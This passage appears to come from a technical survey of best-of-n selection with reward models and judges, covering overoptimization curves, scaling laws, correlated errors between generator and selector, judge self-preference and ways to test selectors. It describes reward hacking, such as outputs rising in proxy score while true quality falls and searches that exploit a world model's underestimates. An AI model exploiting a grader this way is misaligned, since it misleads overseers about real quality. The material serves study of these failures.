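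This selector ranks randomly chosen drafts well, with a correlation of 0.8 between its ranking and the true scores. But the company gets the best result with four drafts, and a worse result with twenty than with one. Unlike independent error, wrongly rewarding a feature can make the result much worse than the average draft.

### Early signs in mathematics and translation

Researchers had noticed such declines before anyone measured them systematically. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained selectors to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. Selection improved accuracy substantially, but accuracy peaked at about 400 solutions per problem and declined with more. They suspected that a larger pool was more likely to contain wrong solutions that the selector would wrongly rate as correct.

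In translation, the selector is often an automatic metric, and a similar metric often grades the result. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) found that choosing translations by quality metrics usually improved them. However, when selection relied on one learned metric that uses only the source sentence and the translation, the results scored very well on a closely related metric, but human raters judged them worse than ordinary translations. In this problem, called metric overfitting, a grader that shares the selector's mistakes will show an improvement even where the true score has fallen.

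### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing the whole curve would have taken far more human judgments than Gao and colleagues could afford, so they replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the better one. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among as many as 60,000 replies from a 1.2-billion-parameter generator.

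The gold score of the winners first rose and then fell. If R is the gain over a single reply and d is the square root of the KL divergence, the results fit

R = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants for each selector. With β = 0, the gain would be proportional to d. Independent normal noise leads to roughly the same pattern, because the best of n normal draws is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average and the divergence is about log n − 1. The term with β represents the damage, which starts small but grows with the square of d.

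The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the gain can decline slowly as n increases. For example, if the gain peaks at d = 2, it does so at a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 drafts. With 22,000 drafts, the divergence is 9 nats, and the company still keeps three quarters of the maximum gain. The gain reaches zero at about 24 million drafts.

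Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. The predictions matched the results, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores themselves.

Larger selectors did better, and β decreased smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, selectors of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. In the running example, the head of support has compared a few thousand pairs, just above this threshold. The threshold may not apply to her, though. It probably depends on the task, and Gao and colleagues noted that some of their other findings contradicted the result that it was about the same for larger and smaller selectors.

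The paper attributes the β term mainly to replies unlike those in the selector's training data, as in the length example. This is an interpretation, because the experiment measured how far the gold score fell but not which features of the replies caused the fall.

The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for people. Both it and the proxies are reward models built on similar language models, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person. Because the experiment treats the gold model's scores as true, it leaves out the overseer's own mistakes. If the head of support herself overrates flattery, the customers' true score may peak at fewer candidates than hers does.

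### How much selection can the labels support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of additional comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. It has a large stock of possible replies, whose true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each reply is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The overseer compares M pairs without knowing which prompts will come up. The system then picks a relevant reply, but its choices can diverge by at most K nats from those of a generator that knows nothing about the scores. They proved that

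gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

So the gain has two separate limits, one set by the divergence budget K and one by the number of comparisons M.

The proof for K assumes a system that knows every true score. Even this system has to make good replies more likely than the generator does, and every such change increases the divergence. With normally distributed scores, raising the average by Δ takes at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats, so K nats allow a gain of at most σ√(2K). If σ = 1, doubling the gain from 2 to 4 raises the minimum divergence from 2 nats to 8. Best-of-n comes close to this limit when the selector is perfect. With 16 drafts and σ = 1, it gains 1.8, while the limit for the same divergence is 1.9.

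The proof for M works by counting the replies that the overseer's labels give any information about. In M comparisons, she sees at most 2M different replies. Since the scores are independent, her labels contain no information about the other replies, so the best guess for each of their scores is the mean. For a typical prompt, about 2pM of the compared replies are relevant. Even if her labels revealed the exact scores of those replies, the system could do no better than pick the highest-scoring one. The highest of N independent normal scores is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

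Aouad and colleagues also show that a system can achieve at least about 70% of this limit when both K and the number of relevant comparisons are large. The overseer compares every pair within a group of about √(2M) replies, so her labels rank the whole group, and the system picks the best relevant reply from it. Noisy labels do not change the form of the law, because each reply takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

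The law suggests a divergence budget of about log(pM). Since best-of-n has a divergence of about log n − 1, the number of drafts worth generating grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, M. The gain grows much more slowly, since √log M increases by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000.

In this model, a selector never causes overoptimization if it scores each reply by its expected true score given all the labels, as the one in the proof does. Smith and Winkler use the same method to correct the optimizer's curse. The winner's proxy score is then right on average, so choosing a higher-scoring reply cannot lower the expected true score. Once the information in the labels is exhausted, the gain stops growing but does not fall. A selector trained in the usual way may extend a wrong rule to replies that no one has compared, and we can learn little from this model about the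 harm that would do.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula in a larger version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of replies to user prompts from Chatbot Arena. For 128 new prompts, they had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 replies and recorded the highest gold score its choices reached at any n.

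For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and one based on log M explained 99.0%. Curves based on √M and M explained only 80% and 57%. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's actual preference, log M fit the smallest proxies slightly better than √log M. The evidence for √log M over log M therefore comes mainly from the larger proxies, where the difference was statistically significant without label noise. In the noisy tests, √log M explained about 95–96% of the variation.

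The experiment supports the claim that additional comparisons bring quickly diminishing returns. The fits use only the highest point of each curve, so they don't test whether the gain levels off or falls after the peak. Gao and colleagues' experiment is the more direct evidence of a fall.

### Four possible curves

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, asked which curves are possible at all. Let u again be a draft's position in the proxy ranking of everything the generator might write, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let r(u) be the average true score of drafts at that position. Since the winner's position has density n·u^(n−1), its expected true score is

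f(n) = ∫ r(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1

The selector that gives one draft in 1,000 a bonus points to a counterexample to their theorem that, if true scores are bounded, f either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. With this selector, f rises, falls and rises again, and it would still do so if true scores had an upper and a lower limit. The proof relies on a result about averages of a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with n.

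A weaker version is true. The slope of f can be written as

f′(n) = ∫ r′(u) × (−log u) × u^n du

Since −log u is positive, the part of this expression that doesn't depend on n changes sign only where r′(u) does. The result that Khalaf and colleagues used then shows that f can't turn more often than r. If the true score turns at most once along the proxy ranking, as it does when longer replies get better and then worse, the best-of-n curve also turns at most once. It then has one of four shapes, depending on two properties of the ranking:

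| Curve as n grows | Do higher-ranked drafts tend to be better overall? | Do they keep getting better at the very top? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Yes | Yes |
| Rise, then fall | Yes | No, they get worse |
| Fall, then rise | No, they tend to be worse | Yes |
| Steady decline | No, they tend to be worse | No, they get worse |

A second draft helps if higher-ranked drafts tend to be better overall. It changes the expected true score, f(n), by exactly twice the covariance between r(u) and u. As n grows, the chosen draft comes from an ever smaller group at the top of the ranking, and f(n) approaches r(1), the average true score of the drafts with the highest possible rank. More drafts then help if true scores are still rising near the top rank and hurt if they are falling.

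Quality plateaus when the highest-ranked drafts are all about equally good, as with the judge that rates many answers ten out of ten. It also plateaus when the proxy score keeps rising because of a feature that neither helps nor harms the output. Wahi reports an example from a program that revises prompts instead of choosing among drafts. One revision raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by getting the model to imitate the expected wording, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

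Khalaf and colleagues call the peak of a curve that rises and then falls the hacking threshold. For best-of-n, it is where

∫ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is positive for positions above e^(−1/n), which at n = 10 is the top 9.5% of the ranking. Increasing n makes the winner more likely to come from these positions and less likely to come from the rest. The peak is the value of n at which the true score gained from the top positions equals the score lost from the others.

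In one experiment, they controlled the selector's errors. They generated 60,000 replies to a single prompt and set the proxy scores equal to the true ones, except in a small top segment, where they reversed the relationship. As the number of replies grew, the winner's true score rose and then fell. Even a reversal limited to the top 5% had a clear effect from about 50 replies on. In a more realistic test, they trained small selectors with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and had them choose among up to 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. A larger reward model provided the true scores, and in some runs 25% of the training labels were wrong. With several of these selectors, the true score also rose and then fell.

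## How do the generator and the selector affect each other's errors?

The curves in the last section came from one generator paired with one selector. The same selector can make different mistakes with a different generator, because its accuracy depends on the candidates it compares.

The design also assumes that recognizing a good output is easier than producing one. Otherwise, a company with a model good enough to select replies might as well have that model write them.

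### When is checking easier than producing?

The clearest cases where checking an answer is easier than finding one are computational. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. In 3SAT, a standard logic problem, the solver chooses true or false for each variable to satisfy every condition on a list. With 50 variables there are about 10^15 combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the list. Running tests on a program is also much quicker than writing it, although the tests may miss errors.

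Checking a sum by adding the numbers again takes about as much work as the first addition, and it helps only because the same slip is unlikely to happen twice. Checking a fact may be no easier than stating it. For example, a selector can't confirm from memory that a company's referral bonus arrives after thirty days unless it has learned the rule, and a generator that had learned the rule could have stated it.

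Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found roughly this pattern when they tested 37 language models on nine sets of problems. They subtracted the generator's accuracy from the selector's precision, which gives the most that rejection sampling can improve accuracy. The gains were larger for Sudoku, 3SAT and school mathematics than for science, general knowledge and common sense. However, the knowledge tests are normally multiple-choice, so the generator, like the selector, only has to recognize the right answer, which alone would make selection look less useful.

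Results on open questions are somewhat different. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight small models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. During training, it tested whether each model could give the answer and, separately, whether it could judge if a proposed answer was correct. The models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the right one. With more training, the difference usually disappeared as both abilities reached high accuracy.

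Versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 went through the same stages on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could neither recall nor recognize the most obscure facts. They could recognize but not recall somewhat better-known facts, and could do both for the best-known. So a selector that relies on memory is most useful for moderately well-known facts.

The selector can also be out of date. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their small models on changed versions of the facts, the models gave the new answers but often accepted both the old and the new ones as correct. If the company extended its waiting period from fourteen days to thirty, a selector retrained in this way might accept drafts that state either period.

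Checking may be harder than generating in some tasks. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a study in which language models were better at writing test oracles, which specify what a program should do, than at deciding which existing oracles were correct.

### Two meanings of the gap

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made an early measurement of the generator–discriminator gap in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained one language model both to summarize a text on a given topic and to judge whether a summary had flaws. The gap is how much better, on average, the summary the model scores higher out of two is than a single summary. It was positive for summaries and for four artificial tasks, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. Because the same model did both jobs, a stronger selector can't explain the gain.

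Human labelers' ratings were the measure of summary quality, but the labelers overlooked many flaws. They found about 50% more flaws when the model gave them written critiques. The researchers also warned that evaluation isn't always easier than generation. For example, judging a plan for solving climate change may require answering economic questions as hard as the original question.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A checker that approved every step would be right on exactly the share of steps that were written correctly, so the higher share shows that the models caught some of their own errors. It doesn't show that they caught most of them.

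Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues use a similar name for a different quantity in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025). Their generation–verification gap is coverage minus the success rate, which is the part of the possible gain that selection fails to capture. A large gap therefore suggests a weak selector, whereas a large gap in Saunders and colleagues' sense is a favorable sign.

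Their method, Weaver, is meant to shrink the gap by combining individually weak selectors. In the main experiment, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The 33 available selectors were reward models and language-model judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
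| Simple average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote over the answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selector | 91.9% |

Weaver captured 82% of the gain available to a perfect selector. It turns the selectors' scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the least reliable selectors and gives more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. It estimates accuracy mostly from how often the selectors agree. If half of the answers are correct and two selectors err independently, they agree on 68% of the answers when each is right 80% of the time, but on only 52% when each is right 60% of the time. With three or more selectors, the agreement rates are enough to work out each one's accuracy. Weaver also needs labels for about 1% of the questions, to estimate how many answers are correct.

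Real selectors don't err independently, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional one helped less because they shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also performed poorly on a very difficult problem set for which the generator produced few correct answers. But the main result shows that a selector can be useful even if none of its models is much better than the generator. In contrast, when the generator checked its own answers, the results on all four sets were within a percentage point of those from taking the first answer.

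### When the selector shares the generator's mistakes

A selector can check multiple-choice answers by solving each question itself and accepting any answer that matches its own. It then accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If it fails on half of the questions the generator gets wrong, choosing at random among three wrong options each time, it accepts about 17% of the generator's wrong answers.

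Real models choose the same wrong option much more often than that. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to over 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. At that rate, the selector in the example would accept 30% of wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among models that failed the same question, which would raise the figure to 44%.

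Using a model from another company as the selector helps, but less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, and that more accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

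Lu and colleagues found that, for the stronger model families in their study, selection improved most when a model from a different family checked the answers, less when the checker came from the same family, and hardly at all when the generator checked its own answers. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

One likely reason self-checking adds so little is that these models already check their work while solving a problem, so a further check by the same model mostly repeats that work. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

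Giving the selector different information may help more than choosing one from a different model family. Running a program shows what it does, which the model that wrote it may not have foreseen. Even a copy of the generator can check a promised payment date if it can read the customer's file, whereas a selector from another company has to guess without it. Better selectors aren't always worth paying for. Strong generators' mistakes are harder to detect, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found cases where using GPT-4o as the selector helped hardly more than using a model with 7 billion parameters.

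### Do models prefer their own outputs?

A selector might also favor a candidate because it wrote that candidate itself. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight models showed this bias, and revealing the models' names slightly weakened it.

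Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the apparent self-preference in earlier studies is ordinary confusion, because a model that got a question wrong is often a poor judge of other answers to it. They took cases where a judge had to choose between its own wrong answer and another model's correct one, and replaced the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model. A judge that favored its own work should have chosen the replacement less often than its own answer.

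On average, this comparison explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. On reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% and gave other models' wrong answers a higher average. Other judges still showed some self-preference; for Gemma 2 9B on general instructions, it fell from 43.5% to 22.9%.

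The two results are compatible because Ansari and colleagues compared different judges on the same answer, while Roytburg and colleagues compared answers from different writers under the same judge. For example, a model that puts unusual weight on completeness will tend to write thorough answers and rank them higher than other judges do, even if it doesn't recognize them as its own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that recognition may also matter, since judges favored their own outputs more strongly when they correctly identified them.

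In ordinary best-of-n, a selector's general preference for its own outputs may do little harm. All the candidates come from the same generator, so if the selector gives each the same bonus, their order doesn't change. The bonus matters when the candidates come from several models, because it can decide which model's reply wins. It also matters in rejection sampling, where it lets more bad drafts pass the threshold.

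If a pool mixes outputs from different models, the selector shouldn't be told which model wrote each candidate. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a task with no right answers. The judges showed no self-preference when they weren't told the source, but they scored items higher when labelled as their own and lower when labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the source isn't always enough, as the medical rankings show.

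### Candidates found by searching against the selector

Even when the generator and selector are unrelated, the selector's accuracy depends on how the candidates were found. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated robot in a maze. The selector was a world model, which predicts where a sequence of actions will lead. It scored each candidate by its predicted error, the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal, so lower scores were better.

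At each of 300 points in the maze, the researchers took eight candidate action sequences from each of three sources. The first source was recorded actions from similar positions in the training data. The second was a generator trained to propose actions for the current goal. The third was a search that started with random actions and adjusted them in up to 90 steps to lower the predicted error. The researchers then ran every candidate in the simulator to measure its actual error.

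| Source of candidates | Correlation of predicted and actual error | How often the selector picked the best of eight | Actual error of the chosen actions | Average underestimate of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposals for the goal | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |
| Search against the selector | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |

Picking at random would find the best candidate 12.5% of the time. The same selector was therefore useful for recorded and proposed actions, but not for comparing actions found by searching against it.

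The search collects errors because there are two ways to lower the predicted error:

predicted error = actual error − underestimate

An adjustment can lower the predicted error by bringing the robot closer to the goal or by making the model underestimate the error more. The search uses only the prediction, so it can't distinguish the two. In a test at 720 points, the actual error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps, then stopped improving and was 23.4 after 90. Meanwhile, the underestimate nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Choosing from a fixed set is safer because errors that all the candidates share don't affect the ranking.

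Such candidates are also hard to rank for another reason, which applies even if the selector's errors are purely random. In the earlier example, where independent normal noise varies as much as quality does, proxy and true scores have a correlation of 0.71 among ordinary drafts. If every candidate is already the best of 1,000 drafts according to the same selector, the correlation is only about 0.33. The search has already selected for high proxy scores, so the candidates' scores are all similar and the remaining differences are a weak guide to quality.

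The searched actions were still better than the recorded ones. The selector ranked recorded actions most accurately, but people or programs had taken those actions without the current goal in mind, so its choices ended up furthest from the goal. The proposals gave the best results because they were aimed at the goal without exploiting the selector. With 100 proposals to choose from, the actual error at the 720 points was 20.2, lower than at any measured stage of the search.

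This evidence comes from one simulated maze, but the argument also applies to a generator that keeps revising a customer reply until its proxy score stops rising. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that the harder a system optimizes against a selector, the more accurate the selector needs to be. They tested 27 models that score robot behavior. The best ranked whole attempts well enough for selection, but their moment-by-moment scores reflected how far along an attempt was more than whether the task was getting done.

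### How much variety should the candidates have?

If all five drafts for a customer say nearly the same thing, even a perfect selector can't improve the reply much. An imperfect selector loses a larger share of its benefit, because its errors are then large compared with the differences in quality. Suppose the true scores and the selector's random errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Choosing from 16 drafts then raises the expected true score by 1.25. If the standard deviation of the true scores falls to 0.5 while the errors stay the same, the gain drops to 0.39. A perfect selector's gain would only halve, from 1.77 to 0.88.

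Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, may have run into this problem. They trained two selectors, one for replies to adults and one for replies to children, to distinguish replies by GPT-5.1, which served as expert examples, from replies by a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. The selectors' AUC, the probability that a random expert reply scores higher than a random reply from the smaller model, was 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children.

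The researchers then had the selectors choose the best of 16 replies from the smaller model and compared each choice with a random one of the other 15. Another language model judged which was better. Excluding ties, the selected reply won 58.2% of the comparisons. If the selector had always agreed with the judge, it would have won all of them. For adults, the rate was 54.1%, which is not clearly better than chance.

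The researchers noticed that the 16 replies were often similar and suggested this as a plausible explanation, but they didn't test it with more varied replies. The AUC also measured a different skill, telling two models' replies apart. A selector can do that using features that hardly vary within either model's output, and such features don't help it choose among replies from one model.

The usual way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), coverage on a set of programming tasks peaked at 91.0% with a temperature of 2.6, then fell steeply as the model stopped producing valid programs. Fine-tuning the model for coverage added another five points and produced correct programs that differed more in structure. Asking a model to avoid repeating its earlier outputs is simpler, but *Evaluating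 Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) found that this did not reliably increase coverage. The same experiments showed that a higher temperature can make a single output worse while making the set more likely to contain a good one.

More variety raises coverage, but it also produces more candidates unlike those the selector was trained on, and its scores are less reliable on those. How soon this becomes a problem depends on the task. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (2025) tested small selectors on a language model's answers at temperatures from 0 to 1.1. On school mathematics problems, the selectors distinguished right from wrong answers better at higher temperatures, perhaps because the wrong answers were more obviously wrong, but on simple algebra they did slightly better at lower temperatures.

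*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found that coverage kept rising with more candidates while the accuracy of the chosen answers leveled off. When only a few candidates were correct, the selector often ranked a wrong one first. Neither mixing candidates from several generators nor combining several selectors consistently helped. Using a stronger generator and training the selector on the same kind of problems improved results most reliably, but the selector still had difficulty with unfamiliar problems.

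## How can a selector be tested before anyone relies on it?

Developers usually test a selector on held-out pairs, which are comparisons that the overseer made but that played no part in training. Pair accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the selector scores the overseer's preferred reply higher. But best-of-n needs the best reply out of n to one particular question, and a selector can be good at the first task and worse at the second. Here two invented selectors score the five drafts about the referral bonus:

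| Draft | True score | Selector A | Selector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thirty-day rule | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| A handover to a human colleague | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| "In due course" | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| The rule for a different offer | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A promise of payment tomorrow | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Selector A orders eight of the ten pairs correctly and selector B orders seven. But A picks the vague assurance, which is worse than the 4.4 a random pick would average, while B picks the best draft. B's three errors all involve the handover and don't change which draft it picks.

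### The top of the score range

When a selector picks from 64 drafts, its choice scores in the top 1% of everything the generator might write almost half the time. A random pair includes a draft that scores that high only 2% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fault confined to the highest scores can therefore decide what the system returns while barely changing the selector's average accuracy.

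A selector can be tested directly on the candidates it scores highest. The developer labels a set of candidates for quality, then subtracts the average for the whole set from the average for the highest-scoring group. A negative result means the highest-scoring candidates are worse, on average, than random picks. Gui and colleagues applied this test to 13 reward models on five sets of tasks, with 32 answers per question. The top eighth was worse than average in six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task set, all of them in Python programming. With one of those reward models, choosing among 32 programs lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points compared with taking the first program.

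Their results also show that pair accuracy, the rate at which a selector ranks correct answers above wrong ones, is useful. They checked how well different measures predicted where limiting the number of candidates would help. The test of the top group had an AUC of 0.983 and pair accuracy had 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. Cases where a limit would help were rare, so the comparison rests on few examples. Still, pair accuracy seems to be a good warning sign when measured on the actual task with candidates from the actual generator.

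Labels can also give a rough idea of when more candidates will start to hurt. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw, and the wrong answers have the lower mean but the wider spread. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one at about

n = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

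If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.4, this gives 23 candidates. If the larger standard deviation is 1.2 instead, it gives about 270,000, so a small error in measuring the spread can change the answer enormously. Yano and colleagues also propose a version that needs no labels, which splits the scores into two groups and assumes that the higher-scoring group is correct. That assumption fails whenever the selector scores wrong answers higher on average.

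### Comparisons within one question

A judge's scores can agree well with reference scores simply because both are low for questions that every model answers badly. This agreement doesn't help the judge choose among replies to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over all the replies, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Picking the top-scoring reply captured only 21% of the gain available to a perfect selector.

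Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were tied. When Landesberg asked it directly which of two replies was better, the captured share with two candidates rose from 21% to 61%. But with four candidates, comparing every pair did worse than scoring them one by one once he accounted for the computation.

The choice of test candidates matters just as much. Adding one deliberately bad reply to each set raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and the captured share of the available gain to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at distinguishing the other four replies. In a small trial with 24 prompts, all the candidates came from one generator, as they usually do in best-of-n. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured only 2% of the available gain.

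*Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested rubric-based scoring on pairs of replies from a relatively strong model. The scores agreed with a reference judge on only 40–49% of the pairs, depending on how the rubrics were refined. Refining them with excellent replies helped most on these pairs.

Some uses need scores that are comparable across questions, such as rejection sampling with one fixed threshold. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained some reward models only on rating differences between replies to the same prompt, and others to match each prompt's average rating too. The first group had slightly higher pair accuracy (76.1% against 75.3% among the larger models). But when the models picked the best 30% of replies from a pool covering many prompts, the first group's choices were rated about 0.12 points lower on a 0-to-4 scale.

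### What benchmark scores predict

Newer benchmarks test whether a selector can find the best of several replies, which is considerably harder than ordering a pair. If a selector orders 90% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it ranks the best reply above three others 73% of the time and above fifteen others 21% of the time. *RMGAP* (2026) reports both pairwise and best-of-several accuracy for 24 model configurations and notes that a single ranking error is enough to fail the best-of-several test.

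Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 questions for *RewardBench 2*, most with one acceptable reply and three unacceptable ones. They then had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, on seven sets of tasks that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average best-of-16 results, but the correlation was lower for following precise instructions and recalling obscure facts.

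This is good evidence that the benchmark can weed out poor selectors. It is weaker evidence for choosing between two good ones, because the 113 models varied widely in quality, and a high correlation over a wide range can coexist with many reversals in rank among the best models. All the answers also came from one generator.

The link was much weaker for the preferences of individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.26 between its own scores and best-of-n results, and 0.09 for each of two older datasets. All the reported coefficients are multiples of 1/35, which suggests the comparison ranked only six reward models. With so few models, the difference between 0.26 and 0.09 could easily be due to chance.

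### Which wrong answers are in the test?

A test can use the right task but include the wrong kinds of errors. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, November 2026) tested models that judge statements about videos. One question asked what state some jars were in when a cell phone first appeared. The paper paired the true statement, that the jars were partly hidden, with either a denial that the phone ever appeared or a claim that the jars were fully visible. A model can reject the denial by spotting the phone, but it has to check the jars to reject the other claim.

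InternVL3.5-38B was the most accurate of the four main models against denials, at 86.5%. It still reached 74.6% without seeing the video, so most of its success didn't depend on the video. Weng and Huang also used accuracy on denials to choose a model and a way of asking for its verdict. That combination was right about 54% of the time on wrong details in new videos, compared with 63% for the combination chosen by accuracy on wrong details.

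They then had a smaller model write five answers for each of 400 videos, and used the selectors to choose one:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First answer | 44.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B, the best on denials | 47.8–48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, the best on wrong details | 53.3–53.5% |
| Perfect selector | 72.3–72.5% |

Testing on denials therefore lost about five points, or half of the improvement, because the generator rarely made that kind of mistake. Of 100 wrong answers the researchers labelled by hand, 73 got a detail wrong and only three denied the event. A company could avoid this problem by collecting its generator's actual mistakes before building the test.

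A selector's accuracy can also depend on whether it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Using simple animations of hidden objects and switches, Weng and Huang made pairs of videos with the same two descriptions, where the description that was true of one video was false of the other. Three of the models judged both videos correctly for only 5–9% of pairs when they answered directly, but for 70–100% when they wrote out their reasoning first. But on ordinary videos, writing out the reasoning lowered two models' accuracy against denials by about 23 points. A developer should test the selector with the same instructions and output format the final system will use.

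### Is the selector choosing or answering?

A selector that can solve the problem itself may improve the results without using the candidates much. The other November study, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), introduced two controls for this. One counts a choice as correct only if it matches one of the candidates. The other measures the selector's accuracy on the same questions without any candidates and subtracts that from its accuracy when choosing.

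The generator, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos eight times each. Coverage was 78.8%, and a majority vote got 58.9% right.

| Selector | Answering alone | Choosing among candidates | Gain from seeing candidates | Difference from majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

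The weakest selector gained the most from the candidates, but a majority vote would have done better and needs no second model. On another benchmark, Muse Spark scored about one point higher when it answered alone than when it chose among the candidates, so generating them wasted computation, even though its choices beat the majority vote by 7.9 points.

The study's strongest advantage over the vote on the 1,837 questions was no longer statistically significant under the strict scoring rule, after a correction for multiple comparisons. In one test, Phi-3.5-Vision chose option A eight percentage points more often than A was correct. Shuffling the options would reveal this bias, which a simple accuracy figure would not show.

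### Planning from a small pilot

A company can get more relevant evidence from a pilot with its own questions, generator and selector than from any public benchmark. Iyengar built a planner for such pilots, called SPLIT. It typically needs 8 to 64 candidates per task, a correct-or-incorrect label for each one, and the selector's verdicts or scores.

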